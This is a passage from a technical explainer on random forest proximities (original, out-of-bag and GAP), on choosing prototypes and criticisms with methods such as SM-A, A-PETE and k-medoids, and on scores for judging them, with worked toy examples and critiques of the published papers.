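|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bob, Bob, Cara, Dev, Dev | Ann, Eve | Ann, Bob, Cara | Dev, Eve |
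| 2 | Bob, Dev, Dev, Eve, Eve | Ann, Cara | Ann, Bob, Cara | Dev, Eve |
| 3 | Cara, Cara, Eve, Eve, Eve | Ann, Bob, Dev | Bob, Cara, Dev | Ann, Eve |

Leo Breiman and Adele Cutler originally defined the proximity of two cases in a random forest as the share of trees in which they land in the same leaf. Ann and Bob share a leaf in trees 1 and 2 but not in tree 3, so their proximity is 2/3.

This count includes trees whose samples contained both cases, and in those trees the algorithm has already used the labels to separate the classes. When trees grow until their leaves are pure, two in-bag cases from different classes can never share a leaf. The original proximity therefore makes the classes look better separated than they are for new cases. According to the lecture slides, any two cases from different classes have a proximity of zero in deep trees, but this holds only in trees where both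 are in bag. For example, Ann and Eve share a leaf in tree 3, where Ann is out of bag.

The out-of-bag proximity counts only the trees in which both cases are out of bag. Ann and Bob are both out of bag only in tree 3, where they land in different leaves, so their proximity is 0. Ann and Cara are both out of bag only in tree 2, where they land in the same leaf, so their proximity is 1. Two cases are both out of bag in only about 13.5 per cent of trees, or about 68 in a forest of 500, so this proximity is noisier than the original.

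Rhodes, Cutler and Moon (2022), in *Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities*, proposed a third measure, the GAP proximity. It uses the trees in which one case is out of bag and looks for in-bag cases in the same leaf. Written with the bootstrap counts that Yampolsky and colleagues include, the formula is

$$\mathrm{GAP}(i,j) = \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t} \frac{m_t(i,j)}{m_t(i)}$$

The sum runs over the *T*ᵢ trees for which case *i* is out of bag. For each tree, *m*ₜ(*i*) is the number of draws from the tree's sample that land in *i*'s leaf, counting repeats, and *m*ₜ(*i*, *j*) is the number of those draws that are case *j*.

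Ann is out of bag in all three trees. In tree 1 her leaf contains Bob twice and Cara once, so Bob gets 2/3 and Cara 1/3. The only in-bag case in her leaf is Bob in tree 2 and Eve in tree 3, so each gets 1 in that tree. Averaging over the three trees gives the last column.

| Ann's proximity to | Original | Out-of-bag | GAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 0.67 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Cara | 0.67 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Dev | 0 | 0 | 0 |
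| Eve | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |

*Revisiting Forest Proximities via Sparse Leaf-Incidence Kernels* (Aumon, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) shows that most proximities in the literature differ only in how they weight shared leaves. It also shows how to compute these proximities without comparing every pair of cases, so an ordinary processor can handle hundreds of thousands of cases.

### Why GAP proximities add up to one

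Ann's GAP proximities sum to 1. (So do her out-of-bag proximities, but only by chance, since Eve's sum to 0.) To see why this always holds, add the formula up over all cases *j*:

$$\sum_j \mathrm{GAP}(i,j) = \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t} \frac{\sum_j m_t(i,j)}{m_t(i)} = \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t} \frac{m_t(i)}{m_t(i)} = 1$$

The inner sum counts the draws in *i*'s leaf, which is the number the formula divides by. Each out-of-bag tree therefore contributes a total weight of 1, so the average over these trees is also 1.

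GAP proximities reproduce the forest's vote because all the in-bag cases in a pure leaf have the same class, so a tree's whole weight goes to the class it votes for. Ann's GAP proximities give 0.67 to refused applicants and 0.33 to approved ones, matching the out-of-bag vote of two trees to one. Her original proximities give refused applicants 80 per cent of the total. GAP proximities can therefore also explain a single prediction by showing how much each training case contributed to it. *Localized Uncertainty Quantification in Random Forests via Proximities* (2025) uses them this way, treating the forest as a nearest-neighbour method whose measure of distance adapts to the data.

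Rhodes and colleagues found that, across 19 datasets, the error of a vote weighted by GAP proximities was within 0.8 percentage points of the forest's out-of-bag error on every training set. It equalled the forest's test error on 18 of the 19, and they attributed the remaining differences to random tie-breaking. In the lecture slides' results for sonar signals, the forest and the GAP vote both had an error of 13.9 per cent, compared with 21.6 per cent for the out-of-bag proximities.

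The GAP vote is sure to match a count of the trees' votes only if each leaf holds a single class. If the user limits the depth of the trees, a leaf can mix classes, and each tree then splits its weight between them in proportion. The GAP vote then equals the average of the class shares in the leaves, which can favour a different class from the vote count. Suppose a forest has three trees, and an applicant lands in leaves where 51, 51 and 0 per cent of the training applicants were refused. Two of the three trees vote to refuse her, but the average share refused is only 34 per cent. Yampolsky and colleagues tuned the maximum depth for each dataset, so their GAP proximities may not reproduce a count of the trees' votes.

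GAP proximities have three other properties that matter for choosing examples. They are asymmetric: Ann's proximity to Bob is 0.56, but Bob's to Ann is 0, because no tree's sample includes her. They are also small in large datasets. With 400 other training cases, a case's proximities average 0.0025, so most distances, calculated as 1 minus the proximity, are close to 1. A case's proximity to itself is 0, so its distance from itself is 1. This value matters for criticisms, although Rhodes and colleagues write that it does not matter in practice because the vote never uses it. The lecture slides set it to 1 instead.

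### Prototypes in tree space

Sarah Tan, Matvey Soloviev, Giles Hooker and Martin Wells circulated the idea of tree-space prototypes in 2016 and published it in 2020, with a test on people. They used 1 minus the original proximity as the distance and ran a version of k-medoids that measures each case's distance only to prototypes of its own class. Their greedy method, SM-A, adds the case that most lowers the total distance, whatever its class, so a class with several distinct groups can get more prototypes than a uniform one. The user must still choose how many prototypes to search for, and some of the published solutions had too many for a person to take in.

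Karolczak and Stefanowski (2024), in *A-PETE*, automate that decision. The method starts with one imaginary prototype per class, at distance 1 from everything, so the gain from the first real prototype is the sum of its proximities to its class. It then adds prototypes greedily and stops when a gain differs from the previous one by less than a threshold α, normally 5 per cent. The printed pseudocode has a sign error that would end the search after one prototype, and the accompanying text reverses the condition, but the intention is clearly to stop when the gains level off.

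This rule stops adding prototypes when the gain barely changes from one to the next, even if the gains are still large. If there are three classes of 100 cases each, the first prototype might gain 80 and the second, from another class, 78. The difference is under 3 per cent, so the method stops and the third class has no prototype. A smaller α makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

In the experiments, each forest had 1,000 trees of unlimited depth. The scores below come from classifying each test case by its nearest prototype, with the number of prototypes in brackets.

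| Dataset | Forest | SM-A | A-PETE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.93 | 0.92 (8) | 0.92 (7) |
| Diabetes | 0.73 | 0.74 (3) | 0.73 (5) |
| Compass (reoffending) | 0.66 | 0.30 (20) | 0.32 (23) |
| RHC (hospital patients) | 0.75 | 0.74 (12) | 0.73 (9) |
| Handwritten 4s and 9s | 0.99 | 0.97 (14) | 0.97 (19) |
| Guitars and mandolins | 0.69 | 0.70 (16) | 0.70 (6) |

Karolczak and Stefanowski describe the score as a balanced accuracy, but they weight each class by its share of the cases, which gives ordinary accuracy. They also call it fidelity to the forest, although the forest would score 1 if it were. On five datasets a handful of prototypes classifies about as well as 1,000 trees, which is good evidence that shared leaves capture what the forest has learned. Both methods clearly fail on Compass, since 0.32 is worse than a coin toss between two outcomes. A-PETE needed a lower α of 1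 per cent on Compass and RHC. It used ten fewer prototypes than SM-A on the guitars and mandolins but five more on the digits, so its main advantage is that nobody has to choose the number of prototypes.

### How the BlackRock study chooses its examples

Yampolsky and colleagues at the investment firm BlackRock objected that Tan's group had used only the original proximity and chosen only prototypes. They compared straight-line distance with all three proximities and tried two ways of picking prototypes.

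One method is k-medoids within each class. The other looks for high-density points. It sums each case's proximities to its nearest neighbours of the same class, and the case with the highest sum in each class becomes a prototype. It then removes that case and its *k* nearest neighbours and repeats the search on the remaining cases. K-medoids has to account for every case, so a remote group can pull a prototype towards it. The high-density method starts with the densest regions and can leave remote cases without any prototype. The study's tables label its results "partition".

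For both methods, Yampolsky and colleagues chose the number of prototypes that gave the nearest-prototype classifier the highest F1 score, which combines the share of a class's cases the classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. This takes more computation than A-PETE's rule but bases the number on how well the prototypes classify.

GAP proximities depend on the direction of measurement, and only the sum of proximities from the other cases to a given case measures density. Within the refused class, this sum is 1.56 for Bob, 1.11 for Cara and 0 for Ann. The sum in the other direction, from each applicant to the others, cannot exceed 1, and Bob and Cara tie on it. A case that always shares its leaf with the same single case scores as high in that direction as a case close to many others.

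For criticisms, the study uses the witness function with proximities in place of the kernel. It keeps the sign and picks the cases with the highest values, which avoids MMD-critic's problem with over-represented cases. The study's function measures proximities outwards from each case. GAP proximities measured this way sum to one, so a case's average proximity to the *n* training cases is always 1/*n*, and the criticisms are the cases with the lowest average proximity to the prototypes.

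For the five applicants, k-medoids picks Bob and Dev when there is one prototype per class and distances are measured from each case to the prototype. Every applicant's average proximity to the data is 0.20. Ann's average proximity to the two prototypes is 0.28, so her witness value is −0.08, while Cara and Eve get −0.30. Ann has the highest value of these three and is the criticism, which makes sense because she is the applicant the trees disagree about. But Bob and Dev get an even higher value, 0.20, because each has proximity 0 to himself and to the other. The search for criticisms therefore has to leave out the prototypes, as MMD-critic does, or set self-proximity to 1.

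Because the average proximity to the data never varies, the method also loses MMD-critic's preference for groups of cases that the prototypes miss. An isolated applicant and a member of a large overlooked cluster get the same top value if neither ever shares a leaf with a prototype. The method also lacks MMD-critic's log-determinant term, so several criticisms can come from the same spot. The original proximity does not have the sum-to-one property, so its average over the data still favors cases in crowded regions. The choice of proximity therefore affects what counts as a criticism, as well as how accurately the method measures likeness.

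### Alike parts

A prototype from a table of data is a whole row. In *Overlooked and Underutilized*, Karolczak and Stefanowski note that a person can recognise a photograph at a glance but has to read a row of 500 columns one value at a time. *Alike Parts* shortens the reading by marking the important shared features.

The method starts with an importance score for each feature, usually from SHAP, which divides a single prediction among the features as positive or negative shares. It squares each row's scores and divides the squares by their total, so that they add up to 1. It then multiplies the instance's score by the prototype's score for each feature, and keeps the features with above-average products. This is the published example, an apple and its nearest prototype, with the products recalculated from the printed scores.

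| Feature | Apple's score | Prototype's score | Published product | Recalculated product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | −2.77 | −0.97 | 0.18 | 0.013 |
| Weight | −1.08 | −0.20 | 0.02 | 0.000 |
| Sweetness | −1.72 | −3.07 | 0.27 | 0.049 |
| Crunchiness | 1.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Juiciness | 0.19 | −0.52 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Ripeness | 3.65 | 3.16 | 0.51 | 0.234 |
| Acidity | 0.31 | −0.52 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
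| Average | | | 0.14 | 0.042 |

The published products for size, sweetness and ripeness are all above the average, but the published products do not follow from the method's formula. For ripeness, the apple's share is 13.32 out of 27.16, or 0.49, and the prototype's is 9.99 out of 20.93, or 0.48, which gives a product of 0.23. For size, the shares are 0.28 and 0.04, and their product of 0.013 is well below the average of 0.042. Only ripeness and sweetness should therefore be highlighted, and sweetness only just passes. The error does not undermine the idea, but the example shows how easily the set of highlighted features can change.

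The name "alike parts" also overstates the similarity, because the method compares the importance of features and not their values. For one patient in a diabetes dataset, Karolczak and Stefanowski highlight glucose although the patient's reading is 102 and the prototype's is 62. Squaring also removes the sign, so the method can mark a feature as shared even when it pushes the case towards one class and the prototype towards the other.

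Karolczak and Stefanowski also use feature importance to select prototypes. To get prototypes that rely on varied features, they minimise the k-medoids total plus β times the sum of the products. As written, this objective favours prototypes whose important features differ from those of the cases they represent, which would leave fewer similar parts to highlight. An earlier version of the work, *This part looks alike this* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2025), reports that the similarity in importance tended to rise with β, as one would expect if the term were subtracted.

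To check that the new objective does no harm, they measured fidelity, the share of test cases for which the nearest prototype's class matches the forest's prediction. They compared A-PETE, SM-A and G-KM, which picks an equal number of prototypes for each class. In the table, the figure before each arrow is for the plain method and the one after is for the version with SHAP importance. The second column gives the result for the best of three simple models trained to imitate the forest: naive Bayes, logistic regression and a single decision tree.

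| Dataset | Best simple model | A-PETE | G-KM | SM-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple quality | 0.833 | 0.787 → 0.864 | 0.932 → 0.949 | 0.787 → 0.611 |
| Australian rain | 0.932 | 0.930 → 0.892 | 0.956 → 0.935 | 0.893 → 0.887 |
| Breast cancer | 0.947 | 1.000 → 0.965 | 1.000 → 1.000 | 1.000 → 0.851 |
| Diabetes | 0.890 | 0.903 → 0.864 | 0.909 → 0.955 | 0.883 → 0.948 |
| Passenger satisfaction | 0.913 | 0.962 → 0.962 | 0.952 → 0.952 | 0.942 → 0.856 |
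| Wine quality | 0.705 | 0.760 → 0.786 | 0.798 → 0.867 | 0.769 → 0.786 |

The plain G-KM prototypes beat the best simple model on all six datasets, so prototypes can imitate a forest well without feature importance. But the fidelity table does not show how many prototypes were used for each score, and a longer list of prototypes can imitate a forest more easily.

Adding SHAP importance raised fidelity in seven of the eighteen pairings, lowered it in eight and left it unchanged in three. With Tree Interpreter, a faster way of scoring features, fidelity rose in eight and fell in seven. Karolczak and Stefanowski nevertheless report a trend towards better fidelity, with a p-value of about 0.068. A one-sided signed-rank test gives almost the same p-value when it uses the better of the two importance measures in each pairing, but this gives the new objective two attempts and the old objective only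 one. The reported scores also use the settings with the highest fidelity on the test set, and the new objective has an extra setting to tune. The results support the claim that the feature term need not reduce fidelity much, but not the claim that it improves fidelity.

The 2025 version reported far larger gains, with A-PETE's accuracy on the breast cancer data rising from 0.488 to 0.798. In the later paper, the plain method agrees with the forest on every test case in that dataset. Accuracy and fidelity to the forest are different measures, but a method that always agreed with a reasonable forest would not score 0.488, so the earlier baseline was probably badly tuned. The abstract of the 2025 version also says that alike parts improve users' comprehension. Neither paper tests this on people, and the 2026 paper lists that test as crucial future work.

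## Four scores, computed on a small example

Accuracy and fidelity measure how well prototypes can stand in for a classifier. They are of little use for judging criticisms, because a criticism is supposed to be unlike most of its class. Yampolsky and colleagues therefore report four other scores, all calculated from similarities or distances.

| Score | Calculation | Wanted for prototypes | Wanted for criticisms |
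|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier score | Number of cases in the class, divided by the sum of a case's squared similarities to them | Low | High |
| Out-of-distribution (OOD) distance | Distance from the example to the nearest training case | Low | High |
| Compactness | Average distance from a prototype to the cases it represents | Low | Not used |
| Diversity | Average distance between the chosen examples of one kind | High | High |

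The scores can be worked out by hand for the five cases A to E that illustrated MMD-critic. Here they all belong to one class, and the distance between two cases is 1 minus their similarity. The prototypes are B and D, the pair that MMD-critic chose. The criticisms are E and C, which have the highest witness values (0.11 and 0.02).

### Outlier score

For a case *i* in a class of *n* cases, with similarities *s*, the outlier score is

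$$\text{outlier}(i) = \frac{n}{\sum_{j} s(i,j)^2}$$

B's similarities to A, B, C, D and E are 0.8, 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. Their squares add up to 2.48, so B's score is 5 divided by 2.48, or 2.0. E has little similarity to the other examples, so its squares add up to only 1.05 and its score is 4.8.

The 1 in B's list is its similarity to itself, and leaving it out changes the scores a good deal. The last two columns of the table show the scores rescaled within the class, as in Breiman and Cutler's version.

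| Case | Role | Self counted | Self left out | Rescaled, self counted | Rescaled, self left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 2.3 | 4.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| B | prototype | 2.0 | 3.4 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| C | criticism | 2.5 | 4.8 | 0 | 0 |
| D | prototype | 3.6 | 13.5 | 2.8 | 6.1 |
| E | criticism | 4.8 | 100 | 5.3 | 66.6 |

Counting a case's similarity to itself adds 1 to every sum, so no score can exceed the size of the class. This barely changes the scores of typical cases. In a class of 200, a case whose squared similarities to the others add up to 40 scores 4.9 with self-similarity and 5.0 without it. An isolated case whose squares add up to 0.05 scores 190 with it and 4,000 without it. Counting self-similarity therefore narrows the gap between criticisms and prototypes. E scores 2.4 times as high as B with it and about 30 times as high without it.

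The score comes from Leo Breiman and Adele Cutler's work on random forests, where the similarities are proximities. They then rescale it by subtracting the class's median score and dividing by the median absolute deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from that median. According to R Documentation's *outlier* page, the randomForest package for R does this too, starting from a matrix with 1 on the diagonal, so each case's similarity to itself is included. *Quantifying Outlierness of Funds from their Categories using Supervised Similarity* (Desai, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) leaves it out. Yampolsky and colleagues cite that paper for the score, but their definition omits the rescaling and doesn't specify whether to include a case's similarity to itself.

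Rescaling matters when classes differ in size. Desai and colleagues looked for mutual funds that fit poorly in their official category, using 119 categories with between 10 and 500 funds each. If each fund's similarity to itself is counted, a fund that resembles no other scores 10 in the smallest category and 500 in the largest, although it is equally isolated in both. Averaging raw scores over prototypes from several classes mixes these scales.

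Rescaling also allows a common cut-off. Alao and Robnik-Sikonja, in *rfOutliers function*, the documentation of another R package, write that a case scoring above 10 can count as an outlier, and credit the rule to Breiman. E's rescaled score is 5.3 under one self-similarity convention and 66.6 under the other, so E counts as an outlier only under the second.

Other differences between versions are easy to miss:

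- *R/outlier.R* (2019), the source code of the randomForest function, uses the total number of cases in place of the class size. This is harmless, because multiplying every score in a class by the same number changes the median and the deviation in proportion.
- The same code replaces a sum of 0 with 1 to avoid dividing by zero. If someone supplies similarities with zeros on the diagonal, a case that resembles nothing at all gets a raw score of 5 in a set of five, while E, which slightly resembles B, gets 100.
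- MathWorks' *outlierMeasure*, the equivalent function in MATLAB, takes the absolute value of the difference from the median. B, the most typical of the five cases, then scores 1.0 and looks more unusual than A, at 0.3.
- Rhodes and colleagues print a formula that divides *n* by each squared proximity separately and then adds the results. One proximity of 0 would make that infinite, so it is presumably a slip.

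GAP proximities cause a deeper problem, because a case's proximities to all the training cases add up to 1. Consider two refused applicants whose GAP proximities all go to other members of a refused class of 100. One always shares her leaf with the same person. Her squared proximities add up to 1, so her score is 100. The other has his proximity spread evenly over 50 people. His squared proximities add up to 1/50, so his score is 5,000. He is in the more crowded part of the class, yet his score is fifty times as high. With self-proximity set to 0, as Rhodes and colleagues define it, no case can score below the size of its class. With self-proximity set to 1, as in the slides *Random Forests for Regression and Classification*, the two applicants would score 50 and 98, and the order would still be wrong.

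Even so, the highest GAP scores can pick out odd cases. Some of the seven highest-scoring MNIST digits shown by Rhodes and colleagues are hard even for a person to read. A digit whose proximities are mostly to other classes has very little proximity to its own class, which raises its score whatever the spread. The score is more doubtful for comparing cases that fit well within their class, as prototypes usually do.

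Small subgroups get high outlier scores under any of these conventions. Suppose a bank approved 95 salaried and 5 self-employed applicants, and similarity is 0.8 between any two applicants in the same group and 0 between the groups. If self-similarity is left out, each salaried applicant scores 1.7 and each self-employed applicant scores 39.1, even though the applicants in both groups are equally similar to one another. If the bank chose prototypes with low scores, it would choose only salaried people, and its loan officers would see no self-employed examples.

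A high outlier score also does not show why a case is isolated. Rhodes and colleagues note that an outlier may resemble another class or be unlike every class. Desai and colleagues report that funds with higher outlier scores tended to have lower returns over the following three years, so the score carries some information about real funds. But it does not distinguish a fund filed in the wrong category from a correctly filed fund with an unusual strategy.

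Yampolsky and colleagues introduce the outlier score as part of "confusability", which they define as 1 minus that score. Confusability would be −1.0 for B and −3.8 for E, but their tables give the outlier score itself. The name comes from Aryal and Keane's *Even-Ifs From If-Onlys* (2024), which instead compares an example's distance to its own class with its distance to another class. The outlier score uses only the example's own class, so it cannot show which other class the example might be confused with.

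### OOD distance

The OOD distance of an example *e* is its distance to the nearest training case:

$$\text{OOD}(e) = \min_{x \neq e} d(e, x)$$

B's nearest neighbours are A and C, both at distance 0.2. D is 0.6 from A and B, and E is 0.8 from B. C, the other criticism, is 0.2 from B, so it has the same OOD distance as the best prototype.

Yampolsky and colleagues print the formula without the condition *x* ≠ *e*, taking the minimum over the whole training set. Every prototype and criticism is itself a training case, so its distance to the nearest training case would always be 0. The formula makes sense for the examples it was designed for, which do not come from the training data.

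Kenny and Keane (2020), in *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning*, describe closeness to the data as a common stand-in for plausibility when testing generated examples. Their program edits an image until the classifier changes its answer, or stops just before it does, and the edited image can look like nothing in the data. Aryal and Keane then applied the test to tables of data, comparing eight methods on seven datasets. The methods produce "semi-factuals", examples that differ from the person's case but get the same decision. Those that return existing cases scored better on plausibility than those that generate new ones. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) still uses the distance to the nearest training case as one of its standard measures.

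A generated example is plausible if such a person could exist. A prototype or criticism is a real record, so a large distance shows only that it has no close neighbours. Yampolsky and colleagues still call this distance "plausibility" and want it to be low for prototypes and high for criticisms, even though a high value would literally mean that a criticism is implausible.

This creates a problem when the data contain errors. E could be a deep-sea diver who is paid twice a year or a clerk whose salary someone typed with an extra zero, and its OOD distance is 0.8 either way. A method that selects criticisms with large OOD distances will find both, and perhaps the typing error first, since a wrong number can be any distance from the right ones. Somebody has to look at the record to tell them apart.

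The opposite mistake is possible too, because the score depends on a single neighbour. If the bank accidentally enters E's record twice, each copy has an OOD distance of 0, as if it were typical. Their outlier score, leaving out self-similarity, falls from 100 to 5.7. Removing duplicates before calculating either score avoids this.

Nobody has shown that a low distance makes an example plausible to people. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) gives the example of a house with 2.312 rooms, which is very close to a house with two rooms but makes no sense. It found no user studies confirming which distance measure matches people's sense of how far apart two cases are.

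The choice of distance can also determine the result. In the earlier table of five refused applicants, the 25-year-old is 32 units from her nearest neighbour when the distance adds up differences in age and debt. The other four are 7 or 8 units from theirs, so she is the most isolated. But the classifier ignores age, and when the distance counts only debt, all five are 5 units from their nearest neighbour.

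### Compactness

To calculate compactness, assign each case to its nearest prototype and average the distances within each prototype's group. A, C and E are nearest to B, at distances of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, so B's compactness is 0.4. D represents only itself and has a compactness of 0. (Some work on neural networks uses the word "compactness" for something different.)

Those two figures follow different conventions. B's 0.4 leaves out B itself, and including it would give 0.3. D is the only member of its group, so it gets a value only if D itself is included. With GAP proximities and a self-proximity of 0, the distance from D to itself would be 1, and D would have the worst possible compactness.

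Compactness is the k-medoids total expressed as an average. A method that uses k-medoids therefore minimises the quantity being scored, which gives it an advantage over the high-density method that Yampolsky and colleagues compare it with. The advantage is larger if the study used the same distance to choose the prototypes and to compute the score.

Adding a prototype never worsens the score. The table shows the best set of prototypes of each size for the five cases. Its last column averages over all five, including the prototypes, which are at distance 0 from themselves.

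| Number of prototypes | Best set | Average distance to nearest prototype |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 0.36 |
| 2 | B, E | 0.20 |
| 3 | B, D, E | 0.08 |
| 4 | B, D, E and either A or C | 0.04 |
| 5 | all | 0 |

A set containing every case has perfect compactness but explains nothing. Tan, Hooker and Wells (2016), in *Tree Space Prototypes*, got such a set when they ran Bien and Tibshirani's ball-covering method on a diabetes dataset, where it chose all 461 training cases as prototypes. Used as a nearest-prototype classifier, the full set classified 76 per cent of test cases correctly, compared with 75 per cent for six prototypes chosen by k-medoids.

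Compactness also depends on how the average is taken. With B as the only prototype, its compactness is 0.45, the average distance to the other four cases. Suppose the method adds C, which is very similar to B. C represents only itself and scores 0. B still represents A, D and E, and its compactness worsens to 0.53. The average over the two prototypes is 0.27, which looks like a large improvement on 0.45. The average over all five cases, the measure in the table, falls only from 0.36 to 0.32. A report that gives compactness should state the number of prototypes and average over cases, so that a prototype representing only itself counts as one case.

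An average can also hide badly represented cases. B's 0.4 combines two close fits with one very poor fit, E, which is the case a user would most need to know about. Reporting the largest distance next to the average would reveal it.

Compactness doesn't account for other classes either. A prototype of the approved class can fit its own group closely and still be very similar to a prototype of the refused class. *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), which studies a kind of neural network that learns its prototypes, adds two scores to address this. "Cohesion" is the average similarity between a prototype and the cases assigned to it, and "separation" is its distance from the nearest prototype of another class. If B and D belonged to different classes, B would have a cohesion of 0.6 and a separation of 0.6.

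### Diversity

For *k* examples *e*, diversity is the average distance over all the pairs:

$$\text{diversity} = \frac{2}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} d(e_i, e_j)$$

B and D are 0.6 apart, so the prototypes have a diversity of 0.6. E and C have nothing in common, so the criticisms have a diversity of 1.0, the maximum when distance is defined as 1 minus similarity. A value above 1 means that distance was measured on a different scale.

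The measure comes from research on counterfactual examples. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, wanted to show a refused applicant several different changes that would have got her the loan, so that she could probably manage at least one. Their method maximises the determinant of a table of similarities. They used the average distance only to evaluate the results, deliberately testing with measures they had not optimised.

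That separation is useful because the average distance can score a set with duplicates above a set without them. Two identical pairs of prototypes, with the pairs at distance 1 from each other, have a diversity of 0.67, while four prototypes that are all 0.6 apart have a diversity of 0.6. The first set shows the user only two different cases. Its determinant would be 0, because identical examples produce identical rows in the table.

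Diversity gives a loan applicant more choice, but its purpose is less clear for prototypes. Yampolsky and colleagues say, when they define the score, that a high value shows a wide range of explanations and good coverage of the data. But when they discuss their results, they describe the lower diversity of their prototypes as a sign of consistency. Any value can count as a success if both readings are allowed, so researchers need to decide whether higher or lower is better before they see the numbers.

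Stray points raise diversity. The three most diverse of the ten pairs all include E: A and E (1.0), C and E (1.0), and D and E (0.9). A mistyped record is likely to be far from every other case, so adding it to the prototypes would raise their diversity without representing other cases.

The meaning of diversity also depends on the number of prototypes. A single prototype has no diversity score, because there are no pairs to compare. With one prototype for each of two classes, diversity is the distance between the two and doesn't measure the range of cases within either class. In a random forest, cases from different classes seldom share a leaf, so this distance will often be close to 1 however well the prototypes were chosen.

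Mothilal and colleagues point out that no method can maximise both diversity and closeness to the original case, so the right balance depends on the use. Their method produced more diverse examples than its competitors, but they were mostly farther from the original case. Prototypes involve a similar trade-off between covering more of the data and staying typical.

### Nearest-prototype F1

Yampolsky and colleagues also report the F1 score of the nearest-prototype classifier on cases held back from training. For each class, it combines precision *P* (the share of right answers among the predictions of that class) with recall *R* (the share of the class that the classifier finds):

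$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

F1 depends on the labels, whereas most of the four scores need only similarities. Suppose A, B, C and E are approved applicants and D is a refused one. A, C and E are all nearest to B, so the prototypes B and D classify all five correctly and F1 is 1, even though B hardly resembles E. Now suppose E had also been refused. E is still nearest to B, so the rule wrongly calls it approved. F1 is 0.86 for the approved class and 0.67 for the refused class, or 0.78 when each class is weighted by its size. E's similarities are the same in both versions, and so are the OOD distance, compactness and diversity.

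F1 therefore checks whether prototypes separate the classes, while compactness checks how closely they fit the cases, and neither is enough alone. F1 also tends to favour longer lists, though the extra prototypes are sometimes worth including. On a dataset of glass samples, Tan and colleagues found that the ball-covering method with forest-based distances reached an accuracy of 0.70 but kept 119 of the 128 training cases as prototypes. K-medoids reached 0.56 with 18 prototypes. On the diabetes data, by contrast, 455 additional prototypes raised accuracy by one percentage point.

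Yampolsky and colleagues choose the number of prototypes by F1, separately for each method and distance, so two sets that they compare on compactness or diversity may have different sizes. Without the number of prototypes beside each value, a reader cannot tell whether a better score comes from better-chosen prototypes or from a larger set.

### When the scores disagree

The next table shows the four scores for different pairs of prototypes chosen from the five cases. Outlier scores include each case's similarity to itself, and compactness is the average for the three cases that are not prototypes. The last row gives the average over all ten possible pairs, which is the expected score for a pair chosen at random.

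| Prototypes | Outlier score | OOD distance | Compactness | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2.2 | 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.2 |
| B and D | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.6 |
| B and E | 3.4 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.8 |
| A and E | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 1.0 |
| Random pair | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.65 |

A and B, two similar cases from the same cluster, have the best outlier score and OOD distance. B and E have the best compactness, and A and E have the best diversity. The pair with the smallest maximum mean discrepancy, B and D, is not the best on any of the four scores. Selecting for a low outlier score and a low OOD distance keeps prototypes in crowded regions, while selecting for low compactness and high diversity puts at least one of them near the edges. A method cannot do best on all four, so calling one set of prototypes better than another requires specifying which score matters for the purpose.

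Comparing prototypes with criticisms makes the results look clearer than they are. The criticisms E and C have an average outlier score of 3.6, an OOD distance of 0.5 and a diversity of 1.0, all higher than those of the prototypes B and D, as intended. But the prototypes' OOD distance is the same as a random pair's, and their outlier score is only slightly lower. Criticisms are chosen for being badly represented, so they will usually look more isolated than prototypes even if the prototypes are no better than a random sample. A random baseline, with the same number of cases drawn many times from the same classes, would show how much of the gap is due to the choice of prototypes.

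Group averages also hide individual exceptions to the pattern. D is a prototype, but its outlier score (3.6) and OOD distance (0.6) are both higher than those of C, a criticism (2.5 and 0.2). E accounts for the whole difference between the groups. A study with only a few examples of each kind can easily report every score.

To avoid a biased comparison, Yampolsky and colleagues calculate each distance-based score twice, once with straight-line distance and once with GAP distance, and count one way of choosing examples as better only if it wins on both. Otherwise, prototypes chosen with GAP distance would have an advantage when scored with GAP distance. Scoring twice works only if a study publishes both sets of values or states which distance each value uses. It does not help with problems that both distances share, such as compactness improving as prototypes are added or a mistyped record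 affecting diversity.

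## What the four scores showed on five datasets

Yampolsky and colleagues calculated the four scores and the nearest-prototype F1 for random forests trained on five datasets. They work in finance, where regulators expect firms to explain automated decisions, and one dataset comes from their own business of categorizing investment funds.

### The datasets and the procedure

The diabetes data have 393 rows, two classes and only numerical features. The blood alcohol data have 2,002 rows and both numerical and categorical features. The standard version of the German credit data describes 1,000 loan applicants. The fourth dataset consists of handwritten 4s and 9s, which are easy to confuse. These are probably the 64-pixel images that Desai and colleagues used in their 2023 study of funds, with about 180 images of each digit.

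The last dataset is a March 2024 snapshot of 4,002 funds. The forest uses sixteen features describing each fund's holdings to predict whether the data company Morningstar classified the fund as Large Blend, Large Value or Large Growth.

The researchers split each dataset into five parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other four. They combined two ways of picking prototypes (k-medoids and the high-density method) with four measures of similarity (straight-line distance and the original, out-of-bag and GAP proximities), which gave eight sets of prototypes per dataset, each with its own criticisms.

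The paper reports only one value for each distance-based score, although each was calculated with both straight-line and GAP distance. The funds results are labelled GAP, but the results for the other four datasets have no label, so readers cannot check whether any method scored best on both distances.

### Prototypes as classifiers

Each pair of numbers below gives the F1 score for k-medoids and then for the high-density method.

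| Dataset | Forest | Straight-line | Original | Out-of-bag | GAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.760 | 0.639 / 0.655 | 0.771 / 0.758 | 0.743 / 0.762 | 0.752 / 0.784 |
| Blood alcohol | 0.978 | 0.912 / 0.854 | 0.933 / 0.925 | 0.940 / 0.863 | 0.930 / 0.908 |
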